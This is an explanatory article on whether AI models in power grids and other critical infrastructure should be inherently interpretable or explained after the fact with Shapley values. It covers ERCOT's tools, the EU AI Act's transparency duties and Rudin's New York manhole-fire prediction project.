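# Interpretable models or Shapley-value explanations for AI in critical infrastructure

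## AI in critical infrastructure and what it means to understand a model

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure endangers life or essential services, such as electricity, water, gas, heating, transport and nuclear power. The companies that run these systems have used statistics and simulation for decades. Increasingly, they also use machine-learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting many numbers to past data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such a model takes in features (inputs such as a line's load, air temperature or valve position) and returns a forecast, score, alarm or suggested action. Engineers and computer scientists disagree about how well people must be able to understand a model before a control room relies on it.

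### What the models do

Forecasting is a well-documented use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the non-profit that manages about 90% of the state's electric load, described its tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One model predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and another predicts the demand of large flexible loads, customers that may cut their consumption when prices rise. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. ERCOT also sees machine learning as a way to correct its predictions of inertia, the energy in spinning generators that slows changes in the grid's frequency.

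Operators use other models to detect or anticipate problems. An anomaly detector learns a plant's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. In a waterworks, those readings might include tank levels, flows and pump currents. ERCOT was building an anomaly detector for its electricity market in 2025 because its hand-written rules could miss a pricing error for more than six months. Security assessment determines whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator. The calculations need so much computing that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time, and it hopes learned models will let it study more.

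Utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to service first, Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Other tools help with the many alarms that even ordinary weather can set off in a control room. In its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include utilities, showed aLLarMa, a demonstration program in which a person asks about grid alarms in plain English and a language model explains the results.

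Grid companies still use AI less for daily operations than for planning. In *AI for the Grid*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid companies reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The US government wants to move AI closer to the control room. Its Genesis Mission funds tools that support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

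### Advice and automatic control

A model's output can affect the physical system in two ways. When the model gives advice, its output appears on a screen, and an operator (the person in the control room or plant) decides what to do. Under automatic control, the output moves a switch or valve without anyone deciding whether it should.

GridOptions is an AI tool that advises power grid operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes it as one of the first AI-based decision tools to enter a transmission company's control room. It predicts which power lines will be overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for relieving them, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe arrangements in which the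 AI and the operator both act, or the AI acts alone, but they would explore these only after GridOptions has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

The same model can control a power grid autonomously or advise its operators. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapted an agent trained for fully autonomous control so that it ranked possible switching actions, which the operator tested in a simulation before confirming one. A similar research system, described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), produced recommendations in less than a second. Both systems were demonstrations, but by 2025 GridOptions, which uses a different search method, was in real use as an advisory tool.

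Learned models also control some processes automatically, on a modest scale. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in five other countries surveyed the use of AI in operational technology (the equipment and software that run physical processes) in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They note that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing load or holding a known safe state. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

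Grid companies mostly prefer AI that advises operators to AI that acts alone, according to CSIS. An operator who must approve an action can use an explanation before the action is taken. If the model acts alone, an explanation can only help the people who build the model beforehand or investigate it afterwards.

### Why errors here differ from errors in ordinary software

A fault in ordinary software usually sits in particular lines of code, which a programmer who can reproduce the fault can find and change. In a complex learned model, the fault may be spread across thousands of fitted numbers, and refitting them to fix one case can change the model's output in others. Such models have this problem in any field, but infrastructure adds further difficulties.

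Rare events matter most in critical infrastructure. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, reports that in the Texas cold spell of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 and an extreme case of 67. A forecasting model fitted to ordinary winters would have had no such day in its training data. Its average error over a year would barely reflect this weakness, because one bad morning has little effect on an average over hundreds of days. ERCOT now runs an additional neural network to provide forecasts for some extreme weather.

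Faults also spread, because when an overloaded line disconnects, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how fast and how large a grid failure can be. According to the trade outlet Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all national load in both countries, about 31,500 megawatts in total; restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The cause was a failure to manage voltage, not a faulty AI model. The investigators blamed a "perfect storm of multiple factors", as Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported, and such a combination is unlikely to be well represented in any training data.

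How much time people have depends on the task. A day-ahead plan leaves hours for discussion. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes an operator who sees two forecast problems at seven in the morning and has only a couple of minutes to accept or refuse the one action that would prevent one of them. An explanation on a screen cannot help when events unfold within seconds. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), describes sudden drops and oscillations in the demand of very large customers that happen this fast and leave operators little or no time to respond.

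This is the best argument for automatic control, and the Iberian blackout gives it some support, since the final report found that a lack of automation played a role, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. But CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure. Faster control can stop a cascading failure or make it worse, depending on whether the model is right.

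Finally, conditions drift away from the training data. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grids, issued a high-level alert about data centres and cryptocurrency mines, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC had found that grid companies, though long experienced with conventional loads, generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. Ten years of demand history likewise contains little data on them, and the forecasts of a model fitted to it will continue to look reliable unless someone has arranged for a check.

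### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

A *black-box model* is one too complicated for a person to follow, or one whose workings its owner keeps secret. ERCOT's battery forecast is the first kind. It averages the outputs of seven types of model, several of which combine many smaller models. An engineer can inspect any one piece, but nobody can follow the whole calculation.

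An *inherently interpretable model* has a restricted form so that a person can follow how it computes its output. A short decision tree is the simplest case, and ERCOT suggests one for judging whether a transformer needs maintenance. Such a tree might check whether the oil has run hotter than 90 °C this month and, if so, whether the load has exceeded the rating on more than three days. If both are true, the transformer is due for inspection. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, suits forecasting better. To predict a town's peak demand on a cold Monday, such a model might start from 900 megawatts and add 120 for a temperature of −5 °C, 60 for the hour and 20 for the day of the week, for a total of 1,100. An engineer can plot the temperature curve, notice that it goes flat below −5 °C because the records include few colder days, and redraw it.

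A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate method after training. Say a black-box model also forecasts 1,100 megawatts for that Monday. A second program could rerun the model with altered inputs and report that at +2 °C the forecast would have been 1,010, low enough not to need reserve generation.

An *attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in one output, relative to a baseline, which is a reference case or set of reference data. If the black-box model forecasts 1,100 megawatts and its average forecast is 900, an attribution might assign 130 of the extra 200 to temperature, 50 to the hour and 20 to the weekday. The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which calculates the shares using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players.

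The additive model's numbers and the SHAP attribution's numbers look much the same on a screen, so they are easily confused. The additive model reached 1,100 by adding exactly those terms. The black-box model reached it another way, and SHAP then divided up the result. That division may or may not be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly reports what the model computes. SHAP is attractive because the utility can keep whatever model it likes. ERCOT presents explanation methods as a way to make models easier to understand without loss of accuracy.

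Interpretability is a matter of degree. A decision tree with four questions is easy to check by hand, but one with four thousand is in practice a black box, even though it has the same form. An additive model with several hundred curves is nearly as opaque.

What counts as understanding a model also depends on the reader. Tirupati and Fu (2025), two ERCOT staff members, summarise principles from the US standards institute NIST in their talk *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*. Under these principles, an explanation should suit its audience's expertise and be accurate. These two aims can conflict, since an explanation simple enough for a newcomer may leave out the step that went wrong. EPRI designed aLLarMa to give novice operators more context and experts a shorter text.

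### What designers and operators need

Readers differ in their jobs as well as their expertise. A designer, the engineer or data scientist who builds, tests and repairs a model, needs to find and fix wrong mechanisms in it, while an operator needs to decide whether to act on its current output.

If a night of −12 °C is coming, the temperature curve that goes flat below −5 °C will make the forecast too low. The designer wants to find the flat stretch, trace it to the missing data, change it and confirm that forecasts for milder days have not got worse. That may take weeks, and the designer can inspect every past case. The operator on the night shift cannot repair the model and has perhaps ten minutes to act. A plain warning that tonight's temperature is outside the range of the model's training data would help the operator see that calling in extra generation is the safer course. The full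 set of curves would be of limited use to the operator, but the designer would need more than the warning to know what to fix.

Utilities' complaints divide along similar lines. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the lack of explainability as an obstacle to diagnosing and correcting errors, which is mainly a designer's problem. They list false alarms separately, as a burden on operators' attention. At a 2026 industry panel covered in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, participants wanted to know, before sending out a crew, why an inspection model had flagged a defect. Erin Henley of Duquesne Light said that repeatability mattered more than accuracy because it gives field staff confidence. That is understandable for a user, but a designer needs more than consistency because a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

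Auditors and regulators also need to understand AI models, and their questions stem from legal duties. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is partly a record-keeping failure, which an interpretable model alone would not fix.

Understanding a model is also different from understanding the physical system. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish between knowing how the grid behaves and knowing what the AI can and cannot do, and an operator must learn both. Suppose that a model predicts transformer failures partly from the number of past repair visits. A faithful explanation will show that more visits raise the predicted risk. But crews visit transformers that are already in poor condition, so the explanation doesn't show that cancelling visits would protect them. It correctly describes how the model makes predictions,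 but doesn't identify what causes failures.

Understanding a model is easily confused with understanding the system it models. Tirupati and Fu propose that explainable AI can give insight into the factors that influence large flexible loads, such as weather and price. Strictly, it gives insight into the factors that influence the forecast. These are the same only if the model has picked up the real causes, which has to be checked against physical knowledge or experiment. Knowing the grid well is not sufficient either. ERCOT found that most of its market price anomalies came from erroneous input data, which an engineer could have missed even with a perfect understanding of the power system.

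People disagree about what to require of AI models in critical infrastructure. Some want models designed so that people can read and correct them wherever feasible, and would require a special justification for using a black box. Others would let a utility use the most accurate model available, however complex, and rely on Shapley-value explanations (SHAP) to show which features drove each output. A third group doubts that either kind of understanding keeps a plant safe, and would rather put the effort into rigorous trials and safety barriers that hold when the model is wrong.

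## What laws, regulators and standards require

Legislators and regulators have not fully adopted any of these positions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has the most detailed rules and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. From December 2027, a utility must be able to interpret the output of some of the models it runs, but the Act does not specify what kind of model or explanation would meet this requirement. Elsewhere, most of what regulators have published on explaining AI in infrastructure is advice.

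The Act assigns duties to the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. A company that sells a pressure monitor to a waterworks is the provider, and the waterworks is the deployer. A grid company that builds a model for its own control room is both.

### Which infrastructure models the AI Act covers

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers AI systems used as safety components in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, heating, gas or water. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

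In July 2026 the EU amended the definition of a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system that serves only efficiency, convenience or other aims unrelated to safety does not qualify as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

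The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret point 2 narrowly. A safety component must itself protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify. Whether a backup system could prevent the harm also matters. The duties arise only if a member state has designated the user as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one.

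The Commission leaves oil and hydrogen out of point 2, along with AI safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws govern. Railways and aviation may instead come under the Act through EU product-safety law.

The table gives the main examples from the draft and the European Commission's online summary of it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sorts the cases it covers in the same way.

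| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure monitoring; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance, where separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown; perimeter surveillance | Demand forecasts; forecasts of grid imbalance; outage warnings; anomaly detection whose results an operator checks |
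| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic-flow analysis; predicting maintenance |

On this reading, most models used on power grids today are not subject to the Act's heaviest duties. Demand forecasts are excluded by name. A tool such as GridOptions, which offers an operator several plans for relieving an overloaded line, is not among the examples, but it closely resembles the outage warning. The Commission excludes that warning because it only gives an additional option to a control room that has other safeguards.

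The Commission's boundary between safety components and other tools is hard to follow. An anomaly detector for the grid appears on both sides, and the two descriptions differ in little more than emphasis, since a person makes the decision in both. The Commission also counts detecting worn parts as a safety function, yet it excludes maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines on the grounds that other safeguards exist and the tools are not essential to safe operation. But recital 55 describes safety components as things the infrastructure can function without, and the Commission includes the bridge detector partly for that reason.

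The Commission is right that a false outage warning does not cause an outage, but this argument seems weak because a warning system can also fail to give a warning. An operator who has come to rely on it may then lose the minutes in which a switching action would have helped. The Commission also accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalance can affect grid stability and so the electricity supply, but sees no direct link to harm. A court might disagree, given the exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

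Because the draft gives weight to backups, a plant owner who installs a separate protective system that works even when the model is wrong has a good argument that the model is not a safety component and that there is no duty to make it interpretable. In that respect, the draft suits people who would rather rely on safety barriers than on explanations.

Under Article 6(3), providers may also decide for themselves that a system is exempt from Annex III, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. This exemption is unlikely to help many infrastructure providers because, as McCann FitzGerald point out, a system that directly protects a plant does more than such tasks. The Commission also says that a system that produces a specific recommendation is not merely preparatory.

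### What providers must explain, and to whom

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out the provider's duties to a utility that deploys a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the utility to understand what its output means and make proper use of it. The provider must also supply instructions that state the accuracy it measured in testing, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the measures that allow people to oversee the system.

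Two items in the list of instructions directly concern explanation: the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps the utility interpret that output. The words "where applicable" qualify both of these items but not the item on accuracy.

In the earlier example, the forecasting model's temperature curve goes flat below −5 °C. If that model were high-risk, its provider would have to disclose that accuracy falls on very cold nights, assuming the provider knew this or could have foreseen it. It is much less clear whether the provider would have to let the utility see the curve. The Act therefore comes closer to guaranteeing the plain warning that an operator needs than the view of the model's workings that a designer needs.

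Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs, who in a control room will usually be the operators. The 2026 regulation left it unchanged. The provider must enable these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do and to notice when it malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system, and they should stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The wording cannot settle whether operators can do all this under pressure.

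Article 14 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For a controller that acts within a fraction of a second, oversight has to consist of limits set in advance and a way to take the controller out of service.

Article 86 of the consolidated text gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them and that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", which covers critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, another law firm's guide, reads the exclusion the same way. If a high-risk model led a grid company to disconnect a neighbourhood, Article 86 would not entitle residents to an explanation of the model's role.

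The exclusion fits the European Commission's reasons for the Act. In its overview, *AI Act*, the Commission justifies the law partly by the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision, and gives a job application and a claim for public benefits as examples. Each of those decisions is about one person, who may want to contest it, whereas a pressure alarm isn't about anyone in particular and the people best placed to question it work at the plant.

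Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to prepare technical documentation, which regulators can request to assess whether the system complies. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them. A provider who chose a black-box model would therefore have to record why, but the Act has no rule favouring an equally accurate readable model.

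A utility that buys a general-purpose anomaly detector and turns it into a safety component legally becomes the provider. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the original supplier must then give the utility the necessary documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. Such access helps engineers mainly when the supplier has kept the model's workings private, and much less when the model is too complicated to follow.

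### Whether a Shapley chart would be enough

No provision described here requires an inherently interpretable model. The Act does not specify which types of model are allowed or forbidden, so a provider may use a neural network with millions of parameters if the system meets the other requirements. It is less clear whether that provider could satisfy Articles 13 and 14 by adding a SHAP chart.

What the rules require depends on what "interpret" means. Engineers who call a model interpretable usually mean that a person can follow how it computes its output. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US standards institute NIST uses "explainability" for how a system operates and "interpretability" for what its output means in the context of its purpose. The EU AI Act does not define the term, but Article 13 refers to interpreting "a system's output", which is closer to NIST's usage.

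On a permissive reading, a Shapley chart is enough and may be more than enough. Transparency need only be "sufficient", and its type and degree "appropriate". Article 14 refers to interpretation tools and methods, which would be largely unnecessary if every model had to be readable by itself. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, likewise says that explanation techniques in general contribute to transparent operation under Article 13(1) and directly provide the information relevant to explaining an output. One could even argue that no attribution is needed. If an anomaly detector gives a score of 0.87, and the instructions say that six in ten past scores above 0.8 came before a real fault, an operator can already interpret the score in the everyday sense.

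A stricter reading starts from the requirement that providers *design and develop* systems to be sufficiently transparent, which suggests more than adding a chart at the end. Recital 72 supports this reading by saying that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output *correctly*. If a valve position set off an alarm but the chart gave the largest share to a pump's current, the operator could read the chart perfectly and still misunderstand the alarm. On this reading, a provider would need evidence that the chart is faithful to the model, and an unfaithful chart would not help the provider comply.

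The permissive reading is more convincing about which kinds of model are allowed. If legislators had wanted to exclude black boxes from safety components, they could have said so, and they would hardly have mentioned interpretation tools. But the stricter reading is more convincing about the quality of the explanation, because a misleading chart is unlikely to help anyone interpret an output correctly. A Shapley chart would therefore probably be acceptable as one part of a provider's case, provided it was faithful to the model.

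A Shapley chart could not by itself demonstrate compliance. It may attribute 200 megawatts of a forecast to a temperature of −12 °C without showing that the training data contained no night that cold. Article 13 separately requires information about conditions that affect accuracy, and Article 14 requires that overseers understand the system's limits and can override it. To meet these requirements, the provider of an additive model would also have to write the instructions and give the operator a way to reject the output.

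### When the duties start, and what is still missing

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law. The legislators said they did this mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise compliance were late.

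The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A privately owned utility could therefore run an unexplained model for many years as long as it avoids such changes. The regulation's preamble does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether refitting the same model to a new year of data would count as a significant change. The rule also gives utilities a reason to keep an old black box, because replacing it with a more readable model might bring them under duties they would otherwise avoid.

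The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. It planned to take comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and then adopt a final version. It appears not to have done so by early December. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements themselves, including Articles 13 and 14, and these could give far more detail on what counts as interpretation.

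The standards may matter even more. A *harmonised standard* is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow it, but if they do, authorities presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency and human oversight among the subjects of the standards it has requested. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

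Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on transparency and human oversight as still under development. A companion standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May. If the transparency standard accepts attributions as a suitable technique, most providers will have little reason to offer anything else, but if it requires proof that an explanation is faithful, they will have to test their SHAP charts. The standards committee may therefore decide what "interpret" means for most providers before any court considers it.

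The Commission notes that a critical entity can already require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing contracts, and that other companies may choose to do the same. A utility could also use such a contract to ask for things the Act does not require, such as an additive model or evidence that an attribution is faithful.

### Guidance for operational technology and the US grid

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, dated 3 December 2025, is the broadest international statement on AI in operational technology. The agencies warn that models of a process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety procedures being bypassed. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises their four principles as understanding AI's risks, considering each use carefully, establishing governance and testing, and building in safety practices such as human oversight and transparency. The guidance is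 voluntary, so a plant owner who ignores it breaks no law, but after an accident an insurer or a court might ask why they ignored it.

American grid companies must follow the reliability standards that NERC writes once the federal energy regulator approves them, and they can be fined for violations. These standards mostly govern how companies operate the grid, whatever software they use. One of them, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have procedures for handling poor-quality data and analysis in their real-time assessments. It would presumably cover a learned model that feeds such an assessment, but a company could comply by noticing and handling bad results, without explaining how the model works. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advisory.

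NIST's framework is also voluntary. NIST's most useful contribution here may be an older report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The report calls for explanations that are accurate and suited to their audience. Under another of its principles, "knowledge limits", a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it has enough confidence in its output. This principle may matter most to the operator facing a night colder than any in the training data. Neither an additive model nor a SHAP chart satisfies it without a separate check on the inputs.

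### Nuclear power and aviation

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, sets out shared principles without creating new requirements. The regulators say the care an application needs depends on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A program that sorts maintenance reports needs far less scrutiny than one that could move a control rod. The regulators build on established safety engineering, which requires the plant to stay safe when a component fails, and do not require any particular form of model.

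The paper's advisory status is a poor guide to how strict a regulator will be. Nuclear plants operate under licences, and an owner who wants to give a learned model a role in safety must justify the change under binding rules that predate AI. An inspector who finds an explanation unconvincing can ask for more evidence.

Aviation has the most specific guidance on explanations. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the second issue of a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets objectives for AI that assists people or works with them. It separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot or air traffic controller needs during operation. For explanations during operation, an applicant should work out which outputs need explaining, how much detail the user can absorb, and when the explanation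 should arrive given the urgency. A control room could adopt the same questions with few changes. By those criteria, a chart of forty attributions would be unsuitable for an operator with two minutes to act, but it might well be acceptable for the engineer who investigates the next day.

The concept paper is not binding, but aviation rules may soon become stricter. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Since July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 has required the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Articles 13 and 14, so the meaning of "interpret" will matter in aviation too.

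## The case for models that can be read and corrected

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions than the EU's AI Act sets. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box for these decisions when an inherently interpretable model performs as well, and that explaining the black box afterwards does not solve the problem. Most of the paper's examples come from courts and hospitals, but Rudin came to this view while working on New York City's power grid.

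### The argument step by step

Advocates of interpretable models expect a model used for serious decisions to contain mistakes. Companies often keep their records for purposes other than training models, and a pattern in those records may have nothing to do with how the equipment behaves. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the X-ray machine, not the patient, so the network's accuracy could drop when a hospital changed its equipment.

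If mistakes are likely, someone must be able to find and fix them. An inherently interpretable model makes this easier because an engineer can read the calculation itself, such as the temperature curve that goes flat below −5 °C.

An added explanation is a second calculation, and it can be wrong even when the model is right. Rudin argues that it must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the utility could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which those are. An engineer looking for a fault therefore has to check both the model and the explanation.

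An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model works. Suppose a black box forecasts demand from air temperature, and a simpler model imitates its forecasts using only the calendar month. The imitation will be close in most years, but it will attribute high demand in January to the month. In a mild January, the forecasts will differ because the black box uses temperature. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

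The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against simplified copies of this kind. A SHAP attribution divides up one output by a fixed rule and predicts nothing itself, so it isn't a copy. A handful of numbers will leave out most of a complex model, but that doesn't make them wrong. Whether the shares mislead depends on details such as how the method treats correlated features. Rudin also accepts that added explanations can catch some errors, and writes that even an explained black box would have exposed the "portable" mistake.

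Rudin offers policy-makers two versions of a rule that would require organisations to justify using a black box. The strict version would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. The milder one would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The milder version seems well suited to infrastructure, since a vendor would have to try the simpler model and show the utility what the complex one adds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and several colleagues, returns to the idea and suggests that policy-makers could require interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions.

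### Predicting manhole fires in New York

Every year a few of New York's manholes catch fire, smoke or explode, usually because the insulation on low-voltage cables has broken down. In the late 1990s Con Edison, the city's electricity company, suspected that its old records could help predict failures, and in 2004 it began testing the idea with Columbia University. Many of the company's engineers had not thought manhole events were predictable. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the work.

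The data were in poor shape. Accounting records of cables went back to the 1890s, while the new manhole inspection programme had produced only five years of reports. Dispatchers had typed their notes on past incidents, known as trouble tickets, in shorthand and had written "service box" in at least 38 ways. Rudin and colleagues could at first match only about half of the cable records to a separate table of manholes. They raised the share to about three-quarters by correcting spellings and location codes and by assuming that an uncertain cable ran to the nearest candidate manhole. They then plotted cable lengths and found that about 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, which led them to further mistakes in the data.

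The team gave each manhole a score and ranked the manholes by it. The score was a weighted sum,

f(x) = λ₁h₁(x) + λ₂h₂(x) + … + λₙhₙ(x),

in which each h is a feature of manhole x, such as its number of past incidents, and each λ is the weight the computer fitted to that feature. To choose the weights, the algorithm minimised

Σₖ ( Σᵢ exp(−[f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ)]) )ᵖ,

where i runs over manholes that had a serious event in the training year and k over those that did not. The penalty grows whenever a harmless manhole k outscores a dangerous one i. A large power p makes this especially costly near the top of the list, where the company would send its crews first. The fitting is sophisticated, but an engineer only has to read the weights.

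Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that boosting and support vector machines, two of the more complex methods of the time, brought no improvement over logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. On a fixed set of data, she reports, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved when the team showed the simple models to power engineers, whose comments helped it correct the data and redefine the problem.

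One such comment concerned neutral cables, which are ground cables that normally carry no current. An early model relied on how many of them a manhole contained. Con Edison's staff correctly objected that the number did not belong in the model, as Rudin recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* (2023). Rudin and colleagues explain that crews often added neutral cables after a serious event, and the company had only a recent snapshot of its cables. A high count was therefore often the result of a past fire, but the model used it to predict a future one. Including the count would probably have improved the model's results in a test on past data, because the snapshot was more recent than many of the events the model was supposed to predict.

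To make this kind of checking faster, the team built a "report card" for each manhole that showed its data and the reasons for its rank. Previously, a case study of one manhole had taken days. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes how the tool helped to remove outliers and falsely predictive features.

Rudin and colleagues also found models that made perfect predictions for the wrong reasons. Some records mixed up time zones, so the consequences of an outage appeared to come before it, and the models had learned to predict outages from their consequences. A perfect score at least makes people suspicious, but they may not suspect an error that only raises a mediocre score to a decent one.

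The team then tested the ranking by using data that ended in 2008 to rank the 27,212 manholes of the Bronx by their risk for 2009. Eighteen manholes had a serious event that year. Eight of those were in the top tenth of the list, where a random ranking would have put about two, and the next tenth contained only two more. Eighteen cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but the ranking was clearly better than chance.

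Rudin's later accounts are more dramatic. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she calls her first attempt with a black box "a disaster" and says the simple models became much more accurate than the black boxes. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her April keynote, the black boxes failed in practice because nobody could troubleshoot them. These accounts are compatible with the 1% figure if the black boxes used the unrepaired data and the simple models used the repaired data. But a black box would probably have done about as well as the simple models on the repaired data. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that any reasonable algorithm performs well once the features are well constructed.

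The project is therefore better evidence that readable models help people find bad data than that they predict more accurately. A utility could repair its data with a simple model and then deploy a complex one. In New York, the complex model would have added almost no accuracy, and it would have made another mistake like the neutral-cable one harder to see.

Another of the project's models was harder to read. It ranked the city's thousand or so feeders, the higher-voltage cables that supply the local network, by their risk of failure. By 2008 more than 60% of failures occurred among the 15% of feeders it ranked highest, up from less than 30% in 2005. This model was also a weighted sum, but it used about 300 features and the team refitted it every four hours. Nobody can study 300 weights six times a day, so the engineers looked at charts that added the weights up by category, such as past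 outages or power quality. Rudin herself later cited research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

### Missing facts, typing errors and a wrong air-quality rating

People who use a risk score often have information that the model doesn't use. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but many may not know that they need to.

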